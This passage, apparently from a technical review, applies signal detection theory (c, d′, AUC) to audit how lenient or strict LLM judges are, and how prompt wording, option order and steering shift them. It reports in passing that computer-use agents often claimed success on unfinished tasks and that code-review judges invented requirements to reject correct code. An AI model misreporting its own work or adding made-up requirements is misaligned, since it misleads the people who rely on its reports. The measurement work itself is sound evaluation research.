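An audit can find that a judge is lenient without showing why. A c of −0.95 could come from a low threshold on the evidence, a preference for the word "yes", a preference for whichever option comes first, or a prompt that encourages generosity. The cause matters because changing the wording or option order removes only some of these.

Each of them adds an offset to the verdict logit. An offset that is the same for every response changes only c. If the offset varies between responses, with standard deviation v and no relation to correctness, the spread of the logits grows from σ to √(σ² + v²) and d′ shrinks by the same factor. For example, if v is half of σ, a d′ of 1.39 would drop to 1.24. The test for a pure criterion shift is therefore to change one thing unrelated to correctness, rerun the judge on the same responses, and check whether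 c changes while the AUC stays the same.

### Reversing the question

One such change is to reverse the question, so that "no" becomes the accepting answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with FLIPACT, a benchmark of 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool. The models in it do not judge responses, so the numbers below are only weak evidence about a maths judge, but the method can be applied directly to one.

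Each FLIPACT question describes a physical situation, names a tool and asks whether using it is a wise choice. Language models annotated what each tool does, and a rule computed everything else. The situation has an integer state v, with the goal at 0. The tool moves the state by δμ, where δ is its direction (+1 or −1) and μ its strength from 1 to 3. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to the goal it brings the state:

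ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is yes when ΔU is above zero. A humidifier of strength 2 in a very dry room (v = −2) raises the state to 0, so ΔU is +2. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), the same humidifier raises the state to 5, so ΔU is −2. Both questions require the same knowledge of humidifiers, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

For 44 open models, Dong and colleagues fitted the share of yes answers as

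P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

where σ now stands for the logistic function. The slope a measures discrimination, and τ is the amount of evidence at which the fitted curve crosses one half. A positive τ means that the model is strict. At zero evidence the fitted logit is −aτ. Qwen3-8B, for example, has a = 0.44 and τ = 2.78, which gives a logit of −1.22 and a yes-rate of 23%.

τ needs some care, because it is not the same thing as c. Across models it follows c/d′ almost exactly, so two models with the same c get different values of τ if one discriminates better. The models also paid attention to the sign of the evidence and hardly any to its size. In 9 of the 21 models whose τ was well determined, the yes-rate never reached one half at any level of evidence, so τ is the point where the fitted curve crosses one half and the data never do. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only its sign and rank.

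Of those 21 models, 18 had a positive τ. Size did not determine the sign, since τ was +2.18 for the 2501 release of Mistral-Small-24B and −1.10 for the 2506 release. Anyone who updates a judge to a newer version of the same model should expect to repeat the audit.

Sixteen models also answered three reversed wordings, such as whether using the tool is a mistake. Dong and colleagues recoded these answers so that "no" counted as a decision to use the tool. A preference for the word "no" then makes a model look stricter under the original wording and more lenient under the reversed one:

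τ (original) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed) = τ_d − b

Half the sum of the two is τ_d, the threshold on the evidence. Half the difference is b, the preference for "no". Seven of the sixteen models show the range (values beyond ±3 lie outside the scale of the evidence, so only their sign is reliable):

| Model | τ, original wording | Threshold τ_d | Preference for "no", b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +3.57 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
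| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

In the first four models, the word preference explains nearly all of the apparent strictness. They mostly answered "no" both when asked if the tool was wise and when asked if it was unwise. The other twelve models were still strict after accounting for the word preference. GLM-4-32B and gemma-2-27b look equally strict under the original wording, but only gemma-2-27b has a strict threshold.

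Dong and colleagues checked the method on JEV, a closed model that returns a probability without generating text and so cannot have a word preference. JEV's b was −0.20 with an error of 0.24, so the method did not falsely detect one.

With a judge, the same split is possible for every single response. Let L₁ be the logit of "yes" over "no" for "Is the final answer correct?" and L₂ the same logit for "Is the final answer wrong?". If e is the part that depends on the answer and w is a constant pull towards "yes", then L₁ = e + w and L₂ = −e + w, which gives

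e = (L₁ − L₂)/2

w = (L₁ + L₂)/2

A response with L₁ = 1.4 and L₂ = 0.2 has e = 0.6 and w = 0.8. Without the pull towards "yes", its yes-probability would be 0.65 instead of 0.80. The sign convention for w is the opposite of that for b, which is positive when the judge prefers "no". Recomputing c from the e values of the labelled responses shows how much leniency is left.

The split assumes that the judge weighs the answer equally well under both wordings, which may not be true. For two of the sixteen FLIPACT models, none of the three reversed wordings gave a usable fit. The auditor should therefore first check that L₁ and −L₂ have about the same AUC.

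The reversed question must also be unambiguous. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, argues against questions of the form "don't you agree", because a "yes" to them can mean agreement or disagreement. Braun used more than 37,975 question variations to test whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the models in Braun's study leaned towards "no" in English, and it found a similar bias in its own tests. That benchmark scores each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The equivalent for a judge is the smaller of H and 1 − F, which is a quick screen for bias but doesn't identify its cause.

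### The word "yes" and the act of agreeing

Reversal can miss a bias because saying "yes" and agreeing always go together in a yes/no question, so a preference for one can cancel an aversion to the other. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by asking ten frontier models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also varied the order of the options and, in a further set of trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

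The results are on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no pull. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, comparing the approve and oppose questions gave −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards the option printed last. With neutral labels, its pull towards agreeing was close to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its contrast between the paired questions was only −0.08, so it would pass a reversed-wording test. With A and B as labels, however, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), and the pull recurred with every other set of labels that Huang tried in the same design. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters would thus remove most of Sonnet 4.5's offset but expose Luna's. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, and a correctness judge may behave differently, but the example shows that neutral labels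 do not automatically remove an offset and need their own test.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion by changing the model's internal activations. Their first method, steering, adds a fixed vector to these activations while the model processes a prompt. They derived the vector from the model's own yes and no answers, without labels. On When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a tool, steering made all five models in the main experiment more likely to act. The criterion shifted most in the 2501 release of Mistral-Small-24B, from c = +0.39 to −0.13.

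The effect disappeared for phi-4 when the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the examples and measured the effect on the other. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was no larger than the effect of random vectors. Of sixteen models, eleven moved reliably towards acting, and four of those passed all the control tests.

In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues trained four models to reproduce the next-token probabilities of their own steered copies, which put the shift into the models' weights. For comparison, they also trained the same four models on the correct answers.

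| Model | τ before | τ after copying | a before | a after copying | a after training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 |

Copying moved the criterion (τ) far but changed discrimination (a) by no more than chance could explain. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by one to five points. Training on labels raised a on all four models, moved τ close to zero, and added 17 to 24 points of accuracy, although the better discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks. Moving the criterion alone can improve accuracy much less, because it only trades one kind of error for the other.

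The copied shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where c moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored. Accuracy rose where the model had started out strict, but where it had started out lenient, accuracy mostly held steady or fell by up to four points, and in one case it fell by almost ten. The direction in which to shift the criterion therefore depends on labels from the task at hand.

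One of those benchmarks, QuestBench, gives a real case of unequal spread distorting d′. Its questions ask whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. After copying, Qwen3-8B's c had fallen by 1.99 and its d′ had risen by 0.72, which looks like a large improvement in discrimination. But its AUC had fallen by 0.012. The z-ROC of the original model had a slope s of 1.42, and moving along a straight z-ROC changes d′ by

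Δd′ = −[2(s − 1)/(s + 1)] × Δc

With these numbers the formula predicts a rise of 0.69, so nearly all of the "improvement" came from sliding along an unchanged curve.

It is also doubtful whether steering moved a threshold on the evidence at all. When Dong and colleagues gave the four models the reversed wordings, most of the shift changed sign. After copying, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often under the original wording and 11 points less often under the reversed ones, as it would if it had mainly become more likely to answer "yes". A preference for "yes" does not explain the whole shift, because some of it also appeared on two benchmarks where "yes" is not a possible answer, and there it was larger than in models that had copied a simple preference for "yes". Anyone with access to a judge's logits has little reason to use steering, since on benchmarks with an answer token,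 adding a constant to that token's logit did at least as well in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Models' starting criterion on FLIPACT did not carry over to other benchmarks, although a shift in criterion did. Across 18 models, τ on FLIPACT had a correlation with c of −0.01 on When2Call, −0.02 on QuestBench and +0.19 on When2Tool. The correlation was +0.51 on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, but only +0.21 without the three models with the lowest τ. Discrimination was more consistent, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of the four benchmarks.

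Part of the reason may be that c depends on which answers are available. JEV's c on When2Call was −1.15 when it judged a single statement and +0.02 when it could also choose to ask a question or decline. So a judge's leniency on a general benchmark or in a survey of judges is a poor guide to its leniency with another prompt and task.

### Option order and a stated base rate

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used two manipulations that leave the question itself alone. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions had to say whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The score was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", which corresponds to a verdict logit. Laubrock swapped the order of the two options, and separately added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Neither change gives any information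 about which texts those are. The average changes, ignoring their direction, were:

| Change to the prompt | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Options in the other order | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Base-rate sentence added (50%) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Some order effects were extreme. The base version of OLMo 2 classified 89% of short chat messages as AI-written with the options in one order and none when the order was reversed.

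The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but they were not all noise. In 28 of the 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts, the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero. In 24 of the 72, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. The clearest evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied throughout, where c changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in only 3.

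A judge that accepts almost everything will reach the same ceiling. For the post-trained Qwen3 8B, the higher stated share raised the score by 3.67 on average but changed c by only 0.07. When the yes-probability is the reward, a shift like that changes the reward even if no verdict flips. An auditor should therefore record the average change in the logit as well as the change in c.

A pure criterion shift adds the same amount to every logit, so the spread of the change across texts matters as well as its size. An ideal observer who believed the stated shares would add ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 to the score of every text. The base models added between 0.18 and 1.40, and nearly the same amount for each text (the standard deviation between texts was at most 0.33). Five of the six post-trained models added between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount varied between texts with a standard deviation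 of up to 3.14, so the sentence stating the shares did more than shift their criterion. The shift also depended on the wording of that sentence. Gemma 3 4B's fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the human share was named first. Telling a judge the base rate is therefore an unreliable way to set its criterion.

Laubrock's study is a fairly weak test of whether such uneven shifts damage discrimination, because many of the models had a d′ close to zero, which could not fall much further. The same unevenness could reduce discrimination considerably more in a judge with a d′ of 1.4.

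A few values of d′ were clearly negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on newspaper texts. An offset that is the same for all texts cannot cause this. If a judge's AUC is reliably below 0.5, correcting its criterion will not help.

### Identical answers and a stricter prompt

When a judge compares two responses and can declare a tie, we can test it without labels by showing it the same response twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between exact copies "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor in the dark.

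A judge that passes this test can still favor one position on other pairs. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts. But when the two answers met the same requirements in different words, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. It also picked a winner in all 80 trials where both answers were empty or consisted only of spaces.

Llama behaved very differently on blank inputs than on ordinary text. If a judge scores one response at a time, using its logit for a blank response as its offset may therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

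Usami and colleagues also compared a neutral prompt with a stricter one in a small controlled study, in which Qwen2.5-32B compared answers to ten tasks, each with a checklist of five requirements. Under the neutral prompt, the model preferred one of two equally complete answers in 25.8% of trials, and the strict prompt cut this to zero. But the strict prompt also cut its detection of the smallest real difference, a single requirement, from 94% to 50%, and the model judged the missed cases to be ties.

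The main study used 102 new items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Each item paired the benchmark's preferred answer once with an exact copy and once with a rejected answer of similar length. The strict prompt told the judge to choose only if one response had a material quality advantage, and to declare a tie if the evidence was insufficient. These are the verdicts on the pairs with a real difference, with 204 trials per row:

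| Judge | Prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.794 |

Neither judge preferred one of two identical answers under either prompt, though one strict verdict from Qwen2.5-32B was invalid. The identical-answer test therefore did not show how much the strict prompt reduced the share of right verdicts. That reduction also depends on the judge. When Usami and colleagues ran the same items on two newer models, it was only one point for one model and about two and a half for the other.

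To test whether the strict prompt moved a threshold or weakened discrimination, suppose that a judge measures the better response's advantage with noise, chooses a response when the measured advantage in either direction exceeds t, and declares a tie otherwise. Raising t turns both right and wrong choices into ties. In a rough fit to the counts, assuming normal noise, Qwen2.5-32B's t rises from 0.01 to 0.60 standard deviations under the strict prompt, while the average advantage falls from 0.94 to 0.82, which looks mostly like a threshold shift. For Qwen3.6-35B, t rises only from 0.04 to 0.14, and the average advantage falls from 1.18 to 0.96. Its wrong choices also rise from 23 to 28, which a higher threshold alone cannot cause. However, neither fall in the average advantage is clearly larger than sampling error, and the five extra wrong choices could be chance.

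Testing more items would reduce sampling error but would not show whether an offset is a criterion shift. Each prompt gives only one operating point, which determines discrimination only if the spread of the evidence is known. For example, a yes/no judge might have H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 under a neutral prompt, and H = 0.50 and F = 0.023 under a strict one. Its d′ is nearly the same under both, at 1.99 and 2.00. If both z-ROC lines have a slope of 1, only the criterion has shifted, but if both have a slope of 0.6, the AUC has dropped from 0.91 to 0.85. A comparison of d′ can also mislead in the opposite direction, as in QuestBench, where d′ changed a great deal while discrimination hardly changed.

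If the judge returns a probability, the auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the AUCs under the two prompts on the same responses. A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that discrimination is unchanged, because a real loss can go undetected in a small sample. The auditor has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. Dong and colleagues did this for the models that had copied a shift, using a margin of 0.02, and every change in AUC passed. The same kind of test for the slope a on FLIPACT confirmed that two of the four models were unchanged and was inconclusive for the other two.

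### An order of tests for a judge

The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding. All use the labelled responses from the audit, and every interval should come from resampling prompts.

1. Run the judge twice with the training prompt. Any difference between the logits is noise, and later differences have to exceed it.
2. Swap the order of the options. Half the average difference in the logit is the pull towards the first position. Averaging the two orders, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did, removes a constant pull of this kind.
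3. Reverse the question and compute e and w for each response. Trust the split only if both wordings have about the same AUC.
4. Replace "yes" and "no" with A and B, and use each letter for each verdict in turn. If the judge still favours the affirmative verdict under both the original and the reversed question, it has a pull towards agreeing that a change of labels will not remove.
5. Add a stricter instruction or a stated base rate. Record the average change in the logit, its standard deviation between responses, and the change in AUC. A large average with a small standard deviation and a stable AUC is a criterion shift.
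6. If the judge compares pairs, show it identical answers and also different answers of equal quality, each in both orders.

If c is still strongly negative after the corrections in steps 2 to 4, the judge either has a low evidence threshold for answering yes or finds the policy's wrong answers convincing. The AUC helps distinguish the two, because convincing wrong answers lower it and a low threshold does not.

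## How lenient current judges are, and what changes it

Judges tend to be lenient when they assess written feedback or the work of computer-operating agents, but are often too strict when they review code. Few papers report d′ or c, so comparing their results usually requires converting the reported error rates.

### Converting published error rates

A true positive rate, recall or success recall reported in a paper is normally the hit rate H. The true negative rate, also called specificity or fail recall, is the share of wrong responses that the judge rejects, so the false-alarm rate F is 1 minus that share. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25 has H = 0.96 and F = 0.75. Since z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.75) is 0.67, d′ is 1.08 and c is −1.21.

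Both rates have to come from the same judge and the same responses. If a paper gives only the range of each rate across judges, the two highest values may come from different judges, so they shouldn't be paired. All the values of d′ and c below are converted from published rates, assuming equal spread.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The rates in the example are typical of the judges tested in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Language models commented on the mistakes in 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Fourteen models then judged whether each comment was valid, given the problem, the program, a corrected version and the test results. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models, 5,520 of them as valid and 453 as invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

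Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of correct rejections, at 53.5%, and the lowest hit rate, at 83.8%. The last column gives the share of right verdicts when 92.5% of comments are valid, as they were here:

| Judge or rule | H | F | d′ | c | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.08 | −1.21 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.465 | 1.07 | −0.45 | 82% |
| Four of 14 judges can veto | 0.955 | 0.691 | 1.20 | −1.10 | 91% |

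Gemini caught about twice as many invalid comments as the typical judge, but its d′ was almost the same. Its rates are what the typical judge would produce with a stricter threshold. This reading assumes that each judge's scores are spread equally for valid and invalid comments. If both z-ROC lines had a slope of 0.6, the same rates would imply an AUC of 0.88 for the typical judge and 0.81 for Gemini.

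Accepting every comment would have been right 92.5% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. Because so few comments were invalid, the criterion that minimizes errors is about −2.3, so by that standard even the typical judge was too strict. Its leniency still matters if accepting an invalid comment does more harm than rejecting a valid one, or if the judge later scores a model that makes more mistakes.

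The prompt may have contributed to the leniency. It presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, and the only comment written out in its worked example was valid. Jain and colleagues reported results only for this prompt, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### What a minority veto changes

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate, without labelling every comment, what share of a model's comments were valid. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, so they tried a minority veto, which marks a comment invalid if at least four judges reject it. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept the hit rate at 95.5%. After the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts, the veto's largest error in estimating any model's share of valid comments was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. On unrepaired data that had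 not been used for tuning, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points. Choosing the four-vote threshold required human labels.

The error is small largely because the veto's mistakes cancel out. The veto wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all comments and wrongly rejects about 4.2%, so it overestimates the share of valid comments by only one point. If half the comments were valid and H and F stayed the same, the veto would accept 82% of all comments, overestimating the valid share by 32 points. A rule that estimates average quality well may therefore be a poor way to decide which responses to reward.

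Voting cannot catch an error that every judge misses, and all 14 judges missed the same 26% to 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures). Letting any single judge veto a comment would catch nearly all the other invalid ones, but could reject up to 42% of the valid comments, since all 14 judges accepted only 58% of those.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on a set of difficult comparisons. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

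Jain and colleagues' more accurate method estimates each judge's H and F from labelled comments, then solves for the share of valid comments that best explains how often each judge accepts. This is the average-reward equation with two of its three unknowns estimated from labels. With labels for five models, the largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points, compared with 15.8 points with no labels. The method assumes that a judge's H and F are the same for every model it judges, which is risky during training, as the drift in Zhou's frozen judge showed.

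### Judges of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent carries out a task by clicking, typing and running commands. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 vision-language models judge whether such agents had completed their tasks. Each judge saw the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the last five screenshots. Three people independently labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

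Sun and colleagues plot each judge's hit rate against its rate of correct rejections, which they call the strict–lenient plane. It is the ROC plot with the horizontal axis reversed. A judge on the diagonal is equally accurate on successes and failures, so its c is zero. Twenty-three of the 27 judges were on the lenient side, some of them only slightly. These five show the range, with the last two columns taken from a hard subset of 284 runs:

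| Judge | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c | d′, hard | c, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 0.911 | 0.111 | 2.57 | −0.06 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 0.975 | 0.197 | 2.81 | −0.55 | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 0.730 | 0.078 | 2.03 | +0.40 | 0.23 | +0.63 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 83.3% | 0.985 | 0.279 | 2.76 | −0.79 | 1.07 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 0.998 | 0.537 | 2.79 | −1.49 | 0.09 | −2.21 |

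GPT-5.2 and Doubao have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2 is strict, while Doubao is lenient and has a higher d′. Opus is the most accurate judge but does not have the highest d′, although its difference from Sonnet is within sampling error.

The d′ of 2.79 for Qwen3-VL-30B needs more caution because that judge rejected only one of the 440 successful runs, and the log-linear correction alone lowers its d′ to 2.61. Across all 27 judges, the more lenient ones tend to have higher d′, which could be an artefact of unequal spread. Qwen's leniency on the full set could come mostly from its threshold. On the hard subset, which is mostly runs that human annotators disagreed about, it accepted nearly everything and its d′ was close to zero, so no threshold would make it useful there.

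In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Typically the agent had stopped short of the goal but said it had finished. The prompt warned the judges that the agent's record might wrongly claim success, but they still relied heavily on it. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered accuracy by less than half a point.

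Sun and colleagues also state that this was every judge's leading error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes, but that can't be true of GPT-5.2. Their reported rates imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly accepted only about 45 failed ones.

They then trained their own judge to be less lenient. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 97,000 judgments on which strong models agreed, then trained it with GRPO on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that it tended to accept. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.6%. The hit rate fell from 0.924 to 0.850 and the false-alarm rate from 0.255 to 0.138, so c went from −0.39 to +0.03 while d′ hardly changed, from 2.09 to 2.13. A 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way gained more than nine points of accuracy, although its d′ fell from 2.54 to 2.19.

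Sun and colleagues describe the result as a shift in the judge's operating point. Subtracting a constant from the untrained judge's verdict logit might have achieved much of the same gain, but they did not test this.

### Sixty judge designs

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 judges by combining ten models with three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge assessed 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark. The judges saw the reference answer, which makes the task much easier. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%.

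In this study, "leniency" means the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, not the false-alarm rate. A judge that makes two errors in 600 verdicts, both false accepts, has a leniency of 100%. To convert such figures to d′ and c, we also need to know how many of the answers were correct.

The share of errors that were false accepts ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on 124 answers where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, agreed. But GPT-5.5 made only five errors in 744 verdicts, and Gemini made 27. The majority verdict served as the correct label, so an "error" here means disagreeing with most of the other judges.

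The researchers settled the labels by hand for the 47 answers with less agreement. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 187 of 282 verdicts on these answers wrong, nearly always by accepting an incorrect answer. It may have favoured answers from a model made by the same company.

Longer prompts made nine of the ten models stricter. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one that added principles, steps and many examples. Multiplying those shares by the published error totals gives the counts:

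| Judges | False accepts, minimal prompt | False accepts, long prompt | False rejections, minimal prompt | False rejections, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |

With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones, much as it would with a higher threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra rejected many more correct answers with no net gain in wrong answers caught. Across all ten models, the long prompt raised c by about 0.3 and lowered d′ by 0.3 to 0.4, so it made the judges worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones as well as stricter. This result holds for any share of correct answers from 30% to 70%.

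The long prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response for one critical error even if its answer looked plausible, so some of the extra rejections may reflect a different definition of "correct". Usami and colleagues' strict prompt had a similar drawback. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy or leniency.

### Where judges are strict

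The clearest evidence of strict judging comes from code review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Simulation confirmed the labels. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A judge that rejected 59% of the correct modules and accepted 3.5% of the buggy ones would have a d′ of 1.58 and a c of +1.02.

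*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies models' reasons for rejecting correct code. The models invent requirements, treat efficiency as mandatory, raise rounding issues that the task does not mention, or report boundary errors that do not exist. The models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) were biased against human-written code, possibly because it looks less natural to a language model than model-written code. If so, that part of the strictness would not apply to a policy's responses, which are also model-written.

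Maths judges can be lenient or strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones (d′ = 1.41, c = −0.28). It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, which accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones (d′ = 2.33, c = +0.89). The wrong responses in AceMath's test were artificially corrupted, so its d′ may be lower on the errors a policy would make.

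These studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why one judge is lenient and another strict, but the task clearly matters. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check an agent's work instead of giving a verdict themselves. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to tool-calling tasks, but only 40.2% for code and 27.7% for tasks that required changing a system's state. A program that checks for one expected result can easily reject a valid alternative.

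Wording is another plausible cause. A judge told to look for defects in a code review may find some in correct code. The agent judges had to decide whether a task was complete, and they could see the agent's own claim of success.

Problem difficulty can also change the measured criterion. Across 15 judges, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems lowered the hit rate but had no systematic effect on the correct-rejection rate. If H fell from 0.95 to 0.75 while F stayed at 0.30, d′ would fall from 2.17 to 1.20 and c would rise from −0.56 to −0.07. The judge would look less lenient, but only because correct solutions to hard problems were less convincing.

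*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) found a different pattern in models trained to check their own answers. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 90% of its correct answers and 34% of its wrong ones. On AIME 2024, a harder test, it got 29 of 30 answers wrong and accepted none of the 30. The 70-billion-parameter model was lenient on both tests, accepting 100 of its 115 wrong answers on MATH500 and 19 of 23 on AIME.

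The formulas for H and F don't include the base rate. But a judge trained on data where most answers are correct could learn to accept answers more readily, and Laubrock showed that merely stating a base rate in the prompt can shift the criterion.

### Choosing between judges of equal discrimination

When only hard verdicts are available, the choice depends on the base rate, which can reverse a ranking by accuracy, and on the cost of each kind of error. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong response and m the cost of rejecting a correct one. The expected cost per response is

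π(1 − H)m + (1 − π)Fa

where π is the share of correct responses. If judge 1 is lenient and judge 2 strict, judge 2 is cheaper when

a/m > π(H₁ − H₂) / [(1 − π)(F₁ − F₂)]

When 92.5% of comments are valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better choice than Jain and colleagues' typical judge only if accepting an invalid comment is more than 5.3 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. This threshold falls to 0.43 when half the comments are valid and to 0.11 when a fifth are.

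If the accepted responses will become training data, the share of them that are correct may matter more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives this share as πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]. With a fifth of the comments valid, it is 24% for the typical judge and 31% for Gemini, so most of what either accepts would be wrong.

Leniency is a weak reason to reject a judge that returns a yes-probability. Comparing judges on difficult responses is more useful. Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL-30B have similar d′ values on the full set of agent runs, but only Opus still discriminates meaningfully on the hard ones.

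GPT-5.5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on the full set, with a d′ of 2.56 and a c of −0.11. On the hard runs, its d′ of 0.88 is within sampling error of Opus's 1.03. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 judgments, enough for a modest training run, would cost about $4,000 with Opus and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. When they ran some of the judges repeatedly on the same input, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed, and GPT-5.5 was the most consistent. On these figures, GPT-5.5 is the better choice.

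If two prompts have the same AUC, the one whose criterion exactly matches what the trusted labels measure is usually better. If the judge is too lenient with that prompt, subtracting a constant from the logit is safer than adding stricter instructions, which can also change the ranking.

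## What a criterion shift does to training

Subtracting a constant from a lenient judge's logits leaves its AUC unchanged but can still change how the policy trains, because GRPO uses the sizes of the rewards in a group as well as their order. This criterion shift changes how many responses earn a reward of 1 when verdicts are hard, and how far apart the yes-probabilities are when rewards are soft.

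### The advantage gap under hard verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how far apart GRPO places correct and wrong responses on average when the reward is 1 or 0. Let q be the acceptance rate, πH + (1 − π)F, which is also the average reward. A quantity that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance σ² = q(1 − q). In a large group, a response with reward r therefore has the advantage (r − q)/σ. Correct responses earn H on average and wrong ones earn F, so

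average advantage of correct responses = (H − q)/σ

average advantage of wrong responses = (F − q)/σ

gap = (H − F)/σ = J/σ

Subtracting the group's mean removes q from the numerator, but q still determines σ. The gap therefore depends on the base rate even though J does not.

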